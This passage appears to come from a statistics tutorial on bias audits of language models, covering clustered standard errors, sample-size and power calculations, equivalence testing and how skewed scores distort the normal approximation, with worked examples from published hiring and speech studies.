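Auditors rarely know the ICC in advance, and clusters often differ in size. Clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed, solve both problems by working directly from the scores. In Miller's version, the standard error of a group's mean $\bar{s}$ is equivalent to

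$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Bigl(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Bigr)^2}$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is score $i$ in cluster $c$ and $n$ is the total number of scores. For each cluster, the auditor adds up the distances of its scores from the overall mean and then squares the total.

Suppose one name's scores are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and the group's mean is 0.5. The scores' distances from the mean are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the square of their sum is 0.36. The ordinary formula squares each distance before adding, which gives 0.14. The remaining 0.22 comes from the products of different distances for the same name. If the scores were independent, some would fall above the mean and some below, and these products would mostly cancel over many names.

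The auditor does this for each group and combines the two standard errors in the usual way. When the scores are paired and clustered, the auditor applies the same formula to the differences.

Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors on three benchmarks, using real scores from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM translates each math question into several languages.

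| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

By the design effect formula, these ratios imply an ICC of very roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. The threefold increase comes from DROP, where different questions share a passage. The paper on *evalci* (2026), a Python library that calculates paired and clustered standard errors for model evaluations, wrongly attributes it to sampling the same item repeatedly.

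The simplest remedy is to average each name's scores before testing. The audit then has 20 numbers per group instead of 1,000, and the ordinary formula applies to them. If every name gets equally many prompts, the standard error is almost the same as the clustered one. If the names all get the same prompts, averaging also handles the pairing, because each prompt adds the same amount to every name's average and so drops out of both the gap and the variance. The resulting Z is the 1.7 in the table of Z values above. With 20 numbers per group, the critical value at the 0.05 level is 2.02 under the t-distribution, instead of 1.96 under the normal.

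### Sampling the same prompt again

Repeated replies to one prompt also form a cluster, and their ICC can be much higher than 0.05. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents on two benchmarks, one testing reasoning and tool use and the other testing fact-finding across several documents, usually 64 times per question. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. At those values, ten runs of one question give only as much information as 1.3 to 2.7 independent scores. An auditor who sends 100 prompts ten times each and enters 1,000 scores in the Z formula would therefore overstate the number of independent scores several times over.

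For a fixed number of runs, using more questions is better than repeating each question more times. Mustahsan and colleagues work out a case with 400 runs in which the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each.

Repeats do help if the auditor averages them for each prompt before testing. In Miller's example, which has the same 0-or-1 scores and evenly spread probabilities as the fair model above, two replies per prompt cut the variance of the mean by a third and four cut it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, because the differences between prompts remain. Repeats help more in a paired audit, where most of those differences cancel. If the gap were the same for every prompt, ten replies to each of 100 pairs would measure it as precisely as one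 reply to each of 1,000.

Some auditors avoid repeats by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero. *AHELM* does this and gives each model one try per item. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance. If a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, a temperature of zero turns every chance into a 0 or a 1, which triples the variance between questions. The average score can also shift, and the audit then describes a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

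### Which unit the result applies to

The choice of unit also determines which claim the result supports. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the same reasoning applies to names. If the auditor treats the 20 male names as a sample of male names in general, differences between names are part of the sampling error, and Z is about 1.6. An auditor who wants to say that a chatbot favors men needs this value. If the claim concerns only these 20 names against the other 20, a Z of about 3.0 is correct.

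Sampling a model more times on the same prompt doesn't support conclusions about other prompts. Bolzoni and Capraro asked each model the same question about a nuclear apocalypse 50 times per version. Asking 5,000 times would make the t-statistic much larger, but the result would still apply only to the wordings they used.

A reasonable default unit is the one that carries the group attribute, such as the name or the speaker. *AHELM* instead treats 2,000 recordings as independent when it compares male and female voices on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, although readers record many passages each. The largest t-statistic was −3.22, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which transcribed male voices better. If 40 readers had supplied 50 recordings each, with an ICC of 0.05, the statistic would shrink to −1.73 and no longer be significant. The real ICC could be lower or higher, and the published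 test results don't include it.

### One score per entity

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) faced this problem in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They put the names of politicians, countries and companies into otherwise identical sentences and asked 16 open-weight models to label each sentence, for example as describing a credible or a non-credible action. With three languages and four prompt formats, the audit produced about 1.9 billion data points for 2,412 entities, or roughly 790,000 per entity.

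Elbouanani and colleagues averaged the scores for each entity before testing. Testing each data point separately would have been pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. With one average per entity, their comparison of politicians by gender rests on about 200 women and 780 men. The women had a mean bias score of 0.075 and the men −0.019, a significant gap (p < 0.01) that favors women.

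Before averaging, they also subtracted each sentence's mean score across all entities and divided by the standard deviation of those scores. The subtraction removes differences in mean score between sentences, much as pairing does. Because the averages can be skewed, they used rank-based tests instead of a t-test.

Averaging by entity may not be enough for every comparison. The politicians belong to about 320 parties, and a model may treat members of the same party alike, so the party is arguably the better unit for comparing left and right.

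### Permuting whole voices

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, accounted for the unit in the test itself. They synthesized 24 voices that differ in gender, age and accent, had every voice read the same 120 texts, and tested how well two speech assistants answered questions about the texts. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly for voices with a General American accent and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented voices, a gap of 5.7 percentage points. The gap for Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live was 4.8 points.

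Each accent had 2,880 trials per model but only six voices. The ordinary two-proportion formula treats each trial as if it came from a different speaker, and would give the OpenAI gap a Z of about 7.6. Shamsaie and Modarressi instead used a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one. They shuffled the accent labels by voice, keeping each voice's trials together. Both accent gaps had p-values below 0.001.

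They also checked the test on simulated data with no real gap between the accents but with similar results across trials from the same voice. At a significance level of 0.05, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 5.8% of cases. In theory the rate should not exceed 5% when the voices are interchangeable, so the small excess is probably simulation noise.

Shamsaie and Modarressi calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the texts and keeping the voices fixed. The intervals therefore show how the results might vary with other texts read by the same 24 voices, while the p-values concern the assignment of voices to accents. The p-values don't automatically extend to human speakers, because one synthesizer made all the voices and may render some accents badly. Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge this limit and found similar disparities in recordings of real speech.

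### Similarity scores that reuse the same replies

*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiSCo, a method that compares replies with one another instead of scoring each one separately. FiSCo breaks long replies into claims and gives each pair of replies a similarity between 0 and 1, based on how many claims in one reply the other supports. If a model treats men and women alike, its replies to a man and a woman should be about as similar as its replies to two men or two women. With $k$ replies per group, there are $k^2$ similarities between the groups and $k(k-1)$ within them. FiSCo compares the two averages with Welch's t-test.

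Welch's test assumes the 190 similarities are independent, but they come from only 20 replies, ten per group. Each reply appears in 19 similarities, so one odd reply lowers all 19.

When an auditor ignores names, the p-values are too small, but here they could be wrong in either direction. An odd reply appears in 10 of the 100 similarities between groups and in 9 of the 90 within groups, which is a tenth of each. If it lowers them all by the same amount, both averages fall equally and the difference between them doesn't change. The formula still counts this variation in the standard error, which would make the test too cautious. However, the variation that doesn't cancel may not follow a normal curve, which could produce extra false alarms.

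Xu and colleagues report the share of prompts on which each model's replies differed significantly between groups, which ranges from 5% for Claude 3 Sonnet on gender to 37% for Mistral 7B on race. If the test's false alarm rate were exactly 0.05, a completely fair model would show a significant difference on about 5% of prompts. Without knowing the actual rate, a reader can't tell how much of either figure reflects bias.

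An auditor can check this without querying the model again, because the 190 similarities already cover every pair among the 20 replies. The auditor can shuffle whole replies between the two groups and recalculate the statistic thousands of times.

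## Sample size, variance and the smallest difference the test can detect

Pairing and clustering determine how much information each score carries. The number of scores the auditor then has to collect depends on the size of the gap the audit needs to find. A gap of one reply in a thousand can take half a million replies per group to detect reliably.

### How Z grows with the sample

If both groups have variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ independent scores each, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$, and so

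$$Z = \frac{\text{gap}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

For a fixed gap, Z grows in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so doubling Z takes four times as many scores.

Liu and colleagues found a positive-sentiment gap of 0.09 percentage points between male and female prompts, which was significant with 300,000 pairs (Z = 2.19, p = 0.028). With 30,000 pairs and the same two rates, the standard error would be √10 ≈ 3.2 times larger, Z would be about 0.7 and the p-value 0.49, so the same chatbot would have passed on this measure.

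### The sample size for 80% power

An auditor can work out before collecting any data how many scores a given gap requires. If the true gap is $\delta$, then Z varies from audit to audit around $\delta/SE$, with a standard deviation of 1. The test rejects the null hypothesis when Z exceeds 1.96. (It also rejects below −1.96, but for a positive gap of any detectable size that almost never happens.) For a power of 80%, four fifths of the curve must lie above 1.96, and four fifths of a normal curve lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. The center therefore has to be at 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Setting $\delta/\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$ equal to 2.80 and solving for $n$ gives the number of scores per group:

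$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) describes the factor of 16 as a widely used rule of thumb for online experiments. The factor rises to 21 for 90% power. In the invented audit of twenty scores, with an average variance of 0.040 and a gap of 0.15, a factor of 16 gives a sample size of 29 scores per group.

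When the variances differ, their sum replaces $2\sigma^2$. For the positive-sentiment gap the sum is 0.0501, so the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.0501 / 0.0009² ≈ 485,000 replies per group. The next table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes.

| Replies per group | Z for a gap of 0.09 points | p-value | Power if the true gap is 0.09 points | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
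| 30,000 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 11% | 0.36 points |
| 300,000 | 2.20 | 0.028 | 60% | 0.11 points |
| 485,000 | 2.80 | 0.005 | 80% | 0.09 points |
| 3,000,000 | 7.0 | < 0.00001 | > 99.9% | 0.04 points |

If the true gap were 0.09 points, a study of the original size would miss it two times in five. The 60% power estimate needs some caution because it treats the observed gap as the true one. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.01 to 0.17 points, over which power rises from 6% to 99%. Power calculated from the observed gap only restates the p-value, since every result with Z = 2.2 has an "observed power" of about 60%. The calculation is useful when the auditor chooses beforehand a gap that would matter.

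Low power also distorts significant results. With 300,000 pairs, only observed gaps above 0.08 points are significant. If the true gap were 0.05 points, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it by at least 60%.

### The smallest detectable gap

Auditors often have a fixed budget or an existing dataset, and then it is more useful to turn the formula around:

$$\delta_{\min} = 2.80 \times SE \approx \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

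The smallest detectable gap is the smallest true gap that the test detects 80% of the time. An observed gap can be smaller than this and still be significant, because it only has to reach 1.96 standard errors. The gap of 0.09 points was therefore significant even though the study's smallest detectable gap was 0.11.

For scores of 0 and 1, the variance is largest at a rate of 50%, where $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the smallest detectable gap is $2/\sqrt{n}$. This gap is 6.3 percentage points with 1,000 replies per group and 2 points with 10,000. At a rate of 2.5%, the test can detect a gap of about 2 points with 1,000 replies per group, but that gap is nearly as large as the rate itself.

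Pairing reduces the required sample. If the two groups have equal variances and the paired scores have correlation $r$, the required number of pairs is $1-r$ times the number per group in the unpaired test. At a correlation of 0.5, the positive-sentiment gap would need about 243,000 pairs, and the original study would have been large enough.

Clustering increases the required sample size. Zhou and colleagues give a toy example of a website with repeat visitors. The ordinary formula gives 1,440 visits per group, while a formula that accounts for the similarity of each user's visits gives 949 users, who would make about 4,000 visits. An auditor who plans with the ordinary formula and analyzes with clustered standard errors will get a correct p-value, but the sample will be too small.

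Sampling several answers per question lets the test detect smaller differences if most of the noise comes from randomness in the model's answers. In a worked example from Miller, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

### The smaller group sets the limit

When group sizes differ but variances are equal, the variance of the gap is

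$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)$$

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 outputs, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The term in brackets, $1/n_A + 1/n_B$, is then 1/9,000 + 1/1,000 = 0.00111. Two groups of 1,800 give the same value, so the 10,000 outputs are as informative as 3,600 split evenly. In general, the equivalent evenly split sample is the total multiplied by $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one group's share. Here that factor is 0.36.

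Adding outputs to the larger group hardly helps. Even with unlimited outputs from group A, the audit would match only 4,000 outputs split evenly. Another 1,000 outputs from group B would bring it to about 6,500. (Unequal groups also affect the shape of the Z distribution when scores are skewed, which is a separate problem.)

The sample size for a comparison can be much smaller than the group. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, audited simulated clinical models that predict disease. One of their measures compares the share of true cases the model detects in each group, so only patients who have the disease count toward the sample size. For this measure, a group of 2,000 patients with 40 cases has a sample size of 40.

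They tested 15 patient attributes, such as insurance status, across 16 simulated diseases, and counted how often each attribute showed a significant gap. The rank correlation between that count and the size of the gap was 0.56. When they divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable for that attribute, the correlation rose to 0.78. Group size therefore considerably affects which disparities an audit flags. The data are synthetic, so the exact correlations are probably specific to the simulation.

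Some groups are too small for any disparity to be significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that if a system rejects 90% of people overall, a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members for the result to be significant. A simple probability gives the same limit. The chance that 35 people are all rejected at a 90% rate is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, which is the false alarm rate that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level allows on each side.

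### Planning formulas for fairness audits

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, combine these elements in one formula. They test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance $U_{tol}$, which the auditor may set to zero. The total number of outputs is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\left(\dfrac{\sigma_1^2}{p_1}+\dfrac{\sigma_2^2}{1-p_1}\right)}{(\tau-U_{tol})^2}$$

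Here $\tau$ is the true gap the auditor wants to detect, $p_1$ is the share of outputs from group 1, and the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. The required sample size depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. Detecting a gap of 6 points against a tolerance of 5 takes as many outputs as detecting a gap of 1 point against zero, if the variances are the same.

The best allocation is $p_1 = \sigma_1/(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$, which puts more of the sample in the group whose scores vary more. Zhou and colleagues note that equal groups minimize the total, and that is the special case of equal variances. With the best allocation, the formula becomes

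$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}{\tau-U_{tol}}\right)^2$$

Singh and colleagues apply the sample-size calculation to a model that predicts from US survey data whether a person has a high income. The model predicts a high income for 34.8% of Black respondents and 44.0% of white ones. The variances are 0.227 and 0.246 and the gap is 0.093, so the test needs about 855 people in total, split almost evenly between the two groups.

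Black respondents make up only 7% of the survey data, so an auditor who drew people at random would need about 3,400 by the general formula, four times as many as with oversampling.

The required sample varies greatly between measures of the same model:

| Measure | Gap to detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to have a high income | 0.09 | 855 |
| Share of true high earners identified | 0.11 | 1,379 |
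| Share of true low earners identified | 0.03 | 6,540 |
| Share of "high" predictions that are correct | 0.06 | 4,364 |
| Share of "low" predictions that are correct | 0.003 | 846,671 |

Detecting the gap among true high earners takes 1.6 times as many people as detecting the gap in overall predictions. The high-earner gap is larger, but it needs a bigger sample because low earners contribute no data to it. An auditor who chooses a sample size for one measure and then reports all five will have much more power for some measures than for others.

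The tutorial's null hypothesis is one-sided (the gap is no larger than the tolerance), but its formula uses the two-sided value of 1.96, which is more conservative than necessary. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level would use 1.645 and need about 675 people in the first example.

The formula needs the variances before the audit has produced any scores. Singh and colleagues suggest taking them from earlier audits or a small pilot. For rates, a rough guess is usually enough, because $p(1-p)$ changes little for $p$ between 30% and 70%.

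### Effect size and very large samples

In very large audits, the effect size (the size of the gap) is more informative than the p-value. It can be in raw units, such as percentage points, or in standard deviations, as Cohen's $d$, which is the gap divided by $\sigma$. In terms of $d$, the sample-size rule becomes $n \approx 16/d^2$.

Psychologists often follow Jacob Cohen in calling a $d$ of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Detecting these takes about 400, 64 and 25 scores per group. These labels are a poor guide for fairness audits. The positive-sentiment gap has a $d$ of 0.006, which few people would object to calling negligible. The offence gap in the same study, 36.8% against 40.1%, has a $d$ of only 0.07, well below "small", but it means 33 more offensive replies for every thousand prompts about women.

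The same difficulty arises in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025), which had five models score, from 0 to 100, about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. Each résumé combined work history, education and skills drawn at random from real résumés with a randomly assigned name that signaled race and gender.

In a 2024 preprint that covers only GPT-3.5, An and colleagues report the gaps in detail. They also estimate what would happen if an employer accepted the roughly 35% of applicants who scored 80 or more.

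| Compared with white men | Score gap (points out of 100) | Change in chance of selection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 |

All three score gaps have p-values below 0.001. The overall gap between Black and white applicants was only −0.074 points, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1. It averages two larger gaps in opposite directions, with Black women scoring 0.156 points above white women and Black men scoring 0.303 points below white men. An audit that compared applicants only by race could have missed both gaps.

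The preprint reports a gap of 0.074 with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1, which implies a standard error of about 0.04. The smallest detectable gap for that comparison was therefore roughly 0.12 points on a 100-point scale. The three gaps in the table are around 0.04 standard deviations, which is the shift needed to change the chance of selection by 1.4 percentage points if scores are roughly normal and 35% of them are above the cut-off. This is approximate because GPT-3.5 mostly gave multiples of five. A study with 400 résumés per group, enough to detect an effect that Cohen would call small, would almost certainly have missed all three gaps.

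An and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 random subsamples, each with a fifth of the résumés. The advantage for Black women stayed above 0.20 points in more than 99% of them, so a few unusual résumés don't explain the result. But all the subsamples come from the same experiment, with the same jobs and nearly the same prompt, so they can't show that the gap would appear in a different experiment.

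### Do gaps of this size matter?

A recruiter would not notice a difference of a third of a point out of 100, but An and colleagues argue in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) that a cut-off turns small differences in score into differences in who gets through. They estimate that the gaps could affect about 190,000 Black women, 820,000 white women and 150,000 Black men in the US labor force. These totals assume that employers rely on a model like GPT-3.5 with a cut-off near 80, so they are more an illustration than a forecast. The published paper puts the effect on selection at about 1 to 3 percentage points across the five models.

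Small gaps are also more worrying in software than in human judgment because when many employers use the same scoring tool, a rejected applicant doesn't get a fresh judgment from the next one. Fortune (2026) reports on a study of the hiring tool Pymetrics, in which researchers describe applicants locked out of several companies by the same score. However, when the researchers ran 1,000 applicants through the models for every applicable position, no applicant was rejected by all of them.

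A change of 1.4 points out of 35 is a relative change of about 4%. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses as a benchmark a field experiment in which résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks from human employers than the same résumés with Black-sounding names. That gap was 3.2 points on a base of 6.5%. A later experiment at 108 large companies found a gap of 1.6 points. GPT-3.5's penalty for Black men is close to the human one in raw points, but much smaller relative to the number of people selected. An audit should report both the absolute and relative gaps, along with the base rate.

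Gao and colleagues asked 14 models for a yes-or-no decision on more than 24,000 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 percentage points and white applicants by 2.12, both clearly significant. An and colleagues, also using a very large sample, had found that the same model gave women higher scores than men. The opposite gender gaps in the two experiments are a better reason for doubt than the size of the gaps.

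The two studies used different prompts, résumés and response formats, and any of these could be responsible. The standard error covers only the variation between résumés within a single design. If changing the prompt can reverse a gap, a standard error of 0.04 points greatly understates the auditor's uncertainty about GPT-3.5 as a hiring tool.

The 2024 figures are not a reliable guide to current models. Of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine significantly favored Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and none significantly favored white applicants. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues likewise found that models slightly favored women and non-white candidates. They call the disparities "moderate", while a summary of the work, Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, uses "modest" and "meaningful". A gap in selection rates with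 a confidence interval is more useful than these adjectives because readers can judge whether the gap is large enough to worry about.

### When a non-significant result is read as fairness

In small audits, by contrast, the test can miss a real gap and make the model look fair. Roy and colleagues point out that a non-significant result has at least three possible explanations: the disparity may be absent, the auditor may have looked in the wrong place, or the group may have been too small for the test to detect a gap. The test output looks the same in all three cases.

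The simplest remedy is to report the smallest detectable gap. A result of "no significant difference" is quite reassuring if that gap is 0.5 percentage points, but means very little if it is 15 points. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends publishing the smallest detectable gap with the raw gaps, confidence intervals and group sizes, and treating a group that is too small as unresolved. The auditor can then collect more data or pool similar groups. If neither is possible, the paper suggests other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how it reaches decisions.

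### Equivalence testing

To show that a model is fair enough, the auditor can reverse the burden of proof. Lakens (2017), in a primer for researchers, recommends two one-sided tests, a procedure that drug regulators adopted to check whether two versions of a medicine have practically the same effect. The auditor first chooses a tolerance $\Delta$. The null hypothesis is then that the true gap is at least as large as the tolerance, in one direction or the other:

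$$H_0: |\mu_A-\mu_B| \ge \Delta$$

One test checks whether the gap is significantly above $-\Delta$, and the other whether it is significantly below $+\Delta$. Both must succeed:

$$\frac{(\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B)+\Delta}{SE} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B)-\Delta}{SE} < -1.645$$

The critical value is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because each test is one-sided, with 5% of the normal curve beyond that value. Using two tests doesn't raise the probability of wrongly passing an unfair model above 5%, because the true gap can't be beyond both ends of the tolerance at once. A model passes both tests exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside $\pm\Delta$.

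Suppose that, before the study by Liu and colleagues, an auditor had decided to accept a gap in positive replies of up to 0.2 percentage points. This tolerance is invented, but a real one could come from a legal standard, for example. With 300,000 pairs, the gap is 0.09 points and the standard error is 0.041 points. The two statistics are 0.29 / 0.041 = 7.1 and −0.11 / 0.041 = −2.7, so both tests succeed and the model passes. With 30,000 pairs and the same gap, the statistics are 2.2 and −0.85, so the second test fails.

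| Pairs | Ordinary test of equality | 90% confidence interval (points) | Equivalence test, tolerance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Not significant (p = 0.49) | −0.12 to 0.30 | Inconclusive |
| 300,000 | Significant (p = 0.028) | 0.02 to 0.16 | Within tolerance |

A model can pass the ordinary test more easily when there is less data, whereas in equivalence testing more data makes it easier for an acceptable model to pass.

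*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) builds an audit procedure on this idea. A model passes if the confidence interval lies inside the tolerance and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. Huang and Hooker applied the procedure to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, and all of them failed. Quotes in zip codes where most residents are minorities were $34 to $158 more per year than in white zip codes of comparable risk.

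A company can't pass such an audit by collecting too little data, which is the main attraction for a regulator, but the audit needs a larger sample. If the chatbot were perfectly fair, an auditor would need about 107,000 replies per group to have an 80% chance of passing it at a tolerance of 0.2 points. If its true gap were 0.09 points, the auditor would need about 256,000 per group, because the gap would be only 0.11 points below the tolerance.

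Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula uses only the distance from the true gap to one end of the tolerance. This works when the true gap is close to that end. For a model with no gap, both ends are equally near and either one-sided test can fail, so a sample size calculated for 80% power gives only about 60%.

### An equivalence test in a hiring audit

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) applied the method to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. An earlier study of charitable aid reported that models favor Black applicants when rating them one at a time and penalize some minority applicants when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this also happens with job, loan and medical applications that are identical except for the name.

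None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. They then checked what the audit could have detected, using the earlier study's gaps of 0.090 points on a 1-to-5 rating scale and 0.067 positions in a ranking of four candidates as tolerances.

Black applicants' hiring ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The standard error was 0.023, so the upper end of the 90% interval was about 0.084, just inside the tolerance. The gap is significant only before correction, and it is smaller than the one in the earlier study. It is about 0.04 standard deviations, the same size as the gaps An and colleagues found.

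The hiring rankings were at first too imprecise to be conclusive. Their smallest detectable gap was 0.251 positions, almost four times the tolerance, and the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.325. After Vohra and Ravikiran collected another 12,000 ranked applications, the smallest detectable gap fell to 0.074. The estimated gap was 0.008 positions, the 90% interval stayed within 0.052, and the equivalence test succeeded with p = 0.013. They report that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate, which can raise the error rate somewhat, although a tolerance fixed in advance limits the increase.

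They drew no such conclusion about the loan and medical rankings, where the smallest detectable gaps were 0.132 and 0.232 positions. Without the equivalence tests, all three kinds of ranking would have looked equally fair.

The choice of tolerance is the weak point of this analysis. Even if a gap is smaller than a gap found in a study of charitable aid, it could still cause harm in hiring, where an employer may interview only the candidate at the top of the list.

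## How skewed scores and unequal groups distort the normal approximation

The sample-size and equivalence calculations take the values 1.96, 1.645 and 0.84 from the normal curve, so they assume that Z follows that curve when the null hypothesis is true. In practice it follows the curve only approximately, and in most fairness audits the size of the error depends on how skewed the scores are and how unequal the groups are.

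### What the central limit theorem guarantees

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be independent scores from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where the variance is finite and above zero. The theorem concerns the standardized mean

$$Z_n = \frac{\bar{x}-\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

and its exact statement is

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_z\ \bigl|P(Z_n \le z) - \Phi(z)\bigr| = 0$$

The difference inside the bars is the error from reading a probability off the normal curve at $z$. The largest error over all $z$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Draper and Guo (2021), in *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem*, note that the theorem requires only independence, a common distribution, and a finite, positive variance. A score with a fixed minimum and maximum always has a finite variance, so the theorem covers almost any score an audit would use.

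However, the theorem doesn't give the $n$ needed for a good approximation, and the error can be noticeable even with symmetric data. Abraham de Moivre derived the first version of the approximation in 1733, for experiments like coin tosses. The chance of getting from 41 to 59 heads in 100 fair tosses is 94.3%, but his approximation gives 92.8%. The number of heads is always whole and the normal curve is continuous, so widening the range by half a head on each side greatly improves the fit.

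The theorem also bounds only the absolute error. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for a probability near 50%, but a two-sided test at the 0.05 level uses two tails of 2.5% each, and an error of one point there is 40% of the tail's probability. Draper and Guo recount that George Pólya, who named the theorem in 1920, meant that it was central to probability theory, while many French probabilists take "central" to mean that it describes the center of the distribution and not its tails. The French reading is a useful warning here because small p-values come from the tails.

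### Why toxicity scores are skewed

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is:

$$\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right]$$

Skewness uses cubed distances from the mean, which keep their sign and give large distances far more weight. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero, and a long right tail makes it positive. Von Hippel (2010) explains in *Skewness* that right skewness is common when a variable has a lower limit but no upper one, as with waiting times, and that it also occurs when most values lie near the lower limit. Toxicity scores can't go below 0, and most chatbot replies are harmless, so most scores are near 0 and a few are far above it.

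Suppose that 95% of a chatbot's replies score 0.02 for toxicity and 5% score 0.80. The mean is 0.059 and the standard deviation is 0.17. Each toxic reply is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the cube of 4.4 is about 85, so one reply in twenty produces practically all of the skewness, which is 4.1. (Rare yes-or-no outcomes are skewed for the same reason.)

Scores can also be skewed to the left. Von Hippel's example is an easy exam, where most marks are close to 100%. If an assistant usually gets 5 out of 5 for helpfulness, its ratings will be skewed the same way.

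### How skewness affects the standard error

The expected number of toxic replies in a sample of 100 from this chatbot is five. A sample with one toxic reply and a sample with nine have means equally far from the true mean, 0.031 below and 0.031 above. The sample with one has less spread, so its estimated standard error is 0.0078, compared with 0.0224 for the sample with nine. Z is therefore −4.0 for the low sample and 1.4 for the high one, and the test rejects a true hypothesis about the mean only for the low sample.

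Skewed scores distort the normal approximation because they make the sample mean and the sample standard deviation correlated. For symmetric scores, this correlation is zero. Politis (2016) simulated 250 samples of 30 values from an exponential distribution, which has most of its values near zero and a long right tail, and the correlation was obvious in a plot.

The correlation also reverses the direction of the error. The mean of right-skewed scores is itself right-skewed, so if the auditor knew the true standard deviation, false alarms would mostly come from samples with means that are too high. When the auditor divides by the estimated standard error instead, the error at 1.96 is about three times as large, and most false alarms come from samples with means that are too low.

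### Hall's formula for a single group

Peter Hall worked out in 1988 how much the approximation costs for a single mean. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, restates the result for a 95% confidence interval based on the normal curve. The coverage error, which is the actual share of intervals that contain the true mean minus 0.95, is approximately

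$$\frac{2 \times 0.0584}{n}\left(0.14\,\kappa - 2.12\,\gamma^2 - 3.35\right)$$

Here 0.0584 is the height of the normal curve at 1.96, and $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, which is zero for normal data. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. With 30 scores, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.1168}{30}\,(0.84 - 8.48 - 3.35) = -0.043$$

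The interval therefore covers the true mean about 90.7% of the time instead of 95%, and the corresponding test has a false alarm rate of about 9.3%. Skewness accounts for 3.3 of the 4.3 percentage points of lost coverage.

The constant −3.35 comes from using the normal curve for a statistic with an estimated variance. Owen shows that it disappears with Student's t-distribution, which raises the coverage to about 92.0%. (Hall's normal interval divides the sum of squares by $n$. With the usual $n-1$, its coverage would be about 91.1%.) An auditor who switches from Z to a t-test removes less than a third of the error here, because the t-distribution is symmetric and does not correct for skewness.

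The two-sided formula also hides a larger error. Each tail on its own is off by approximately

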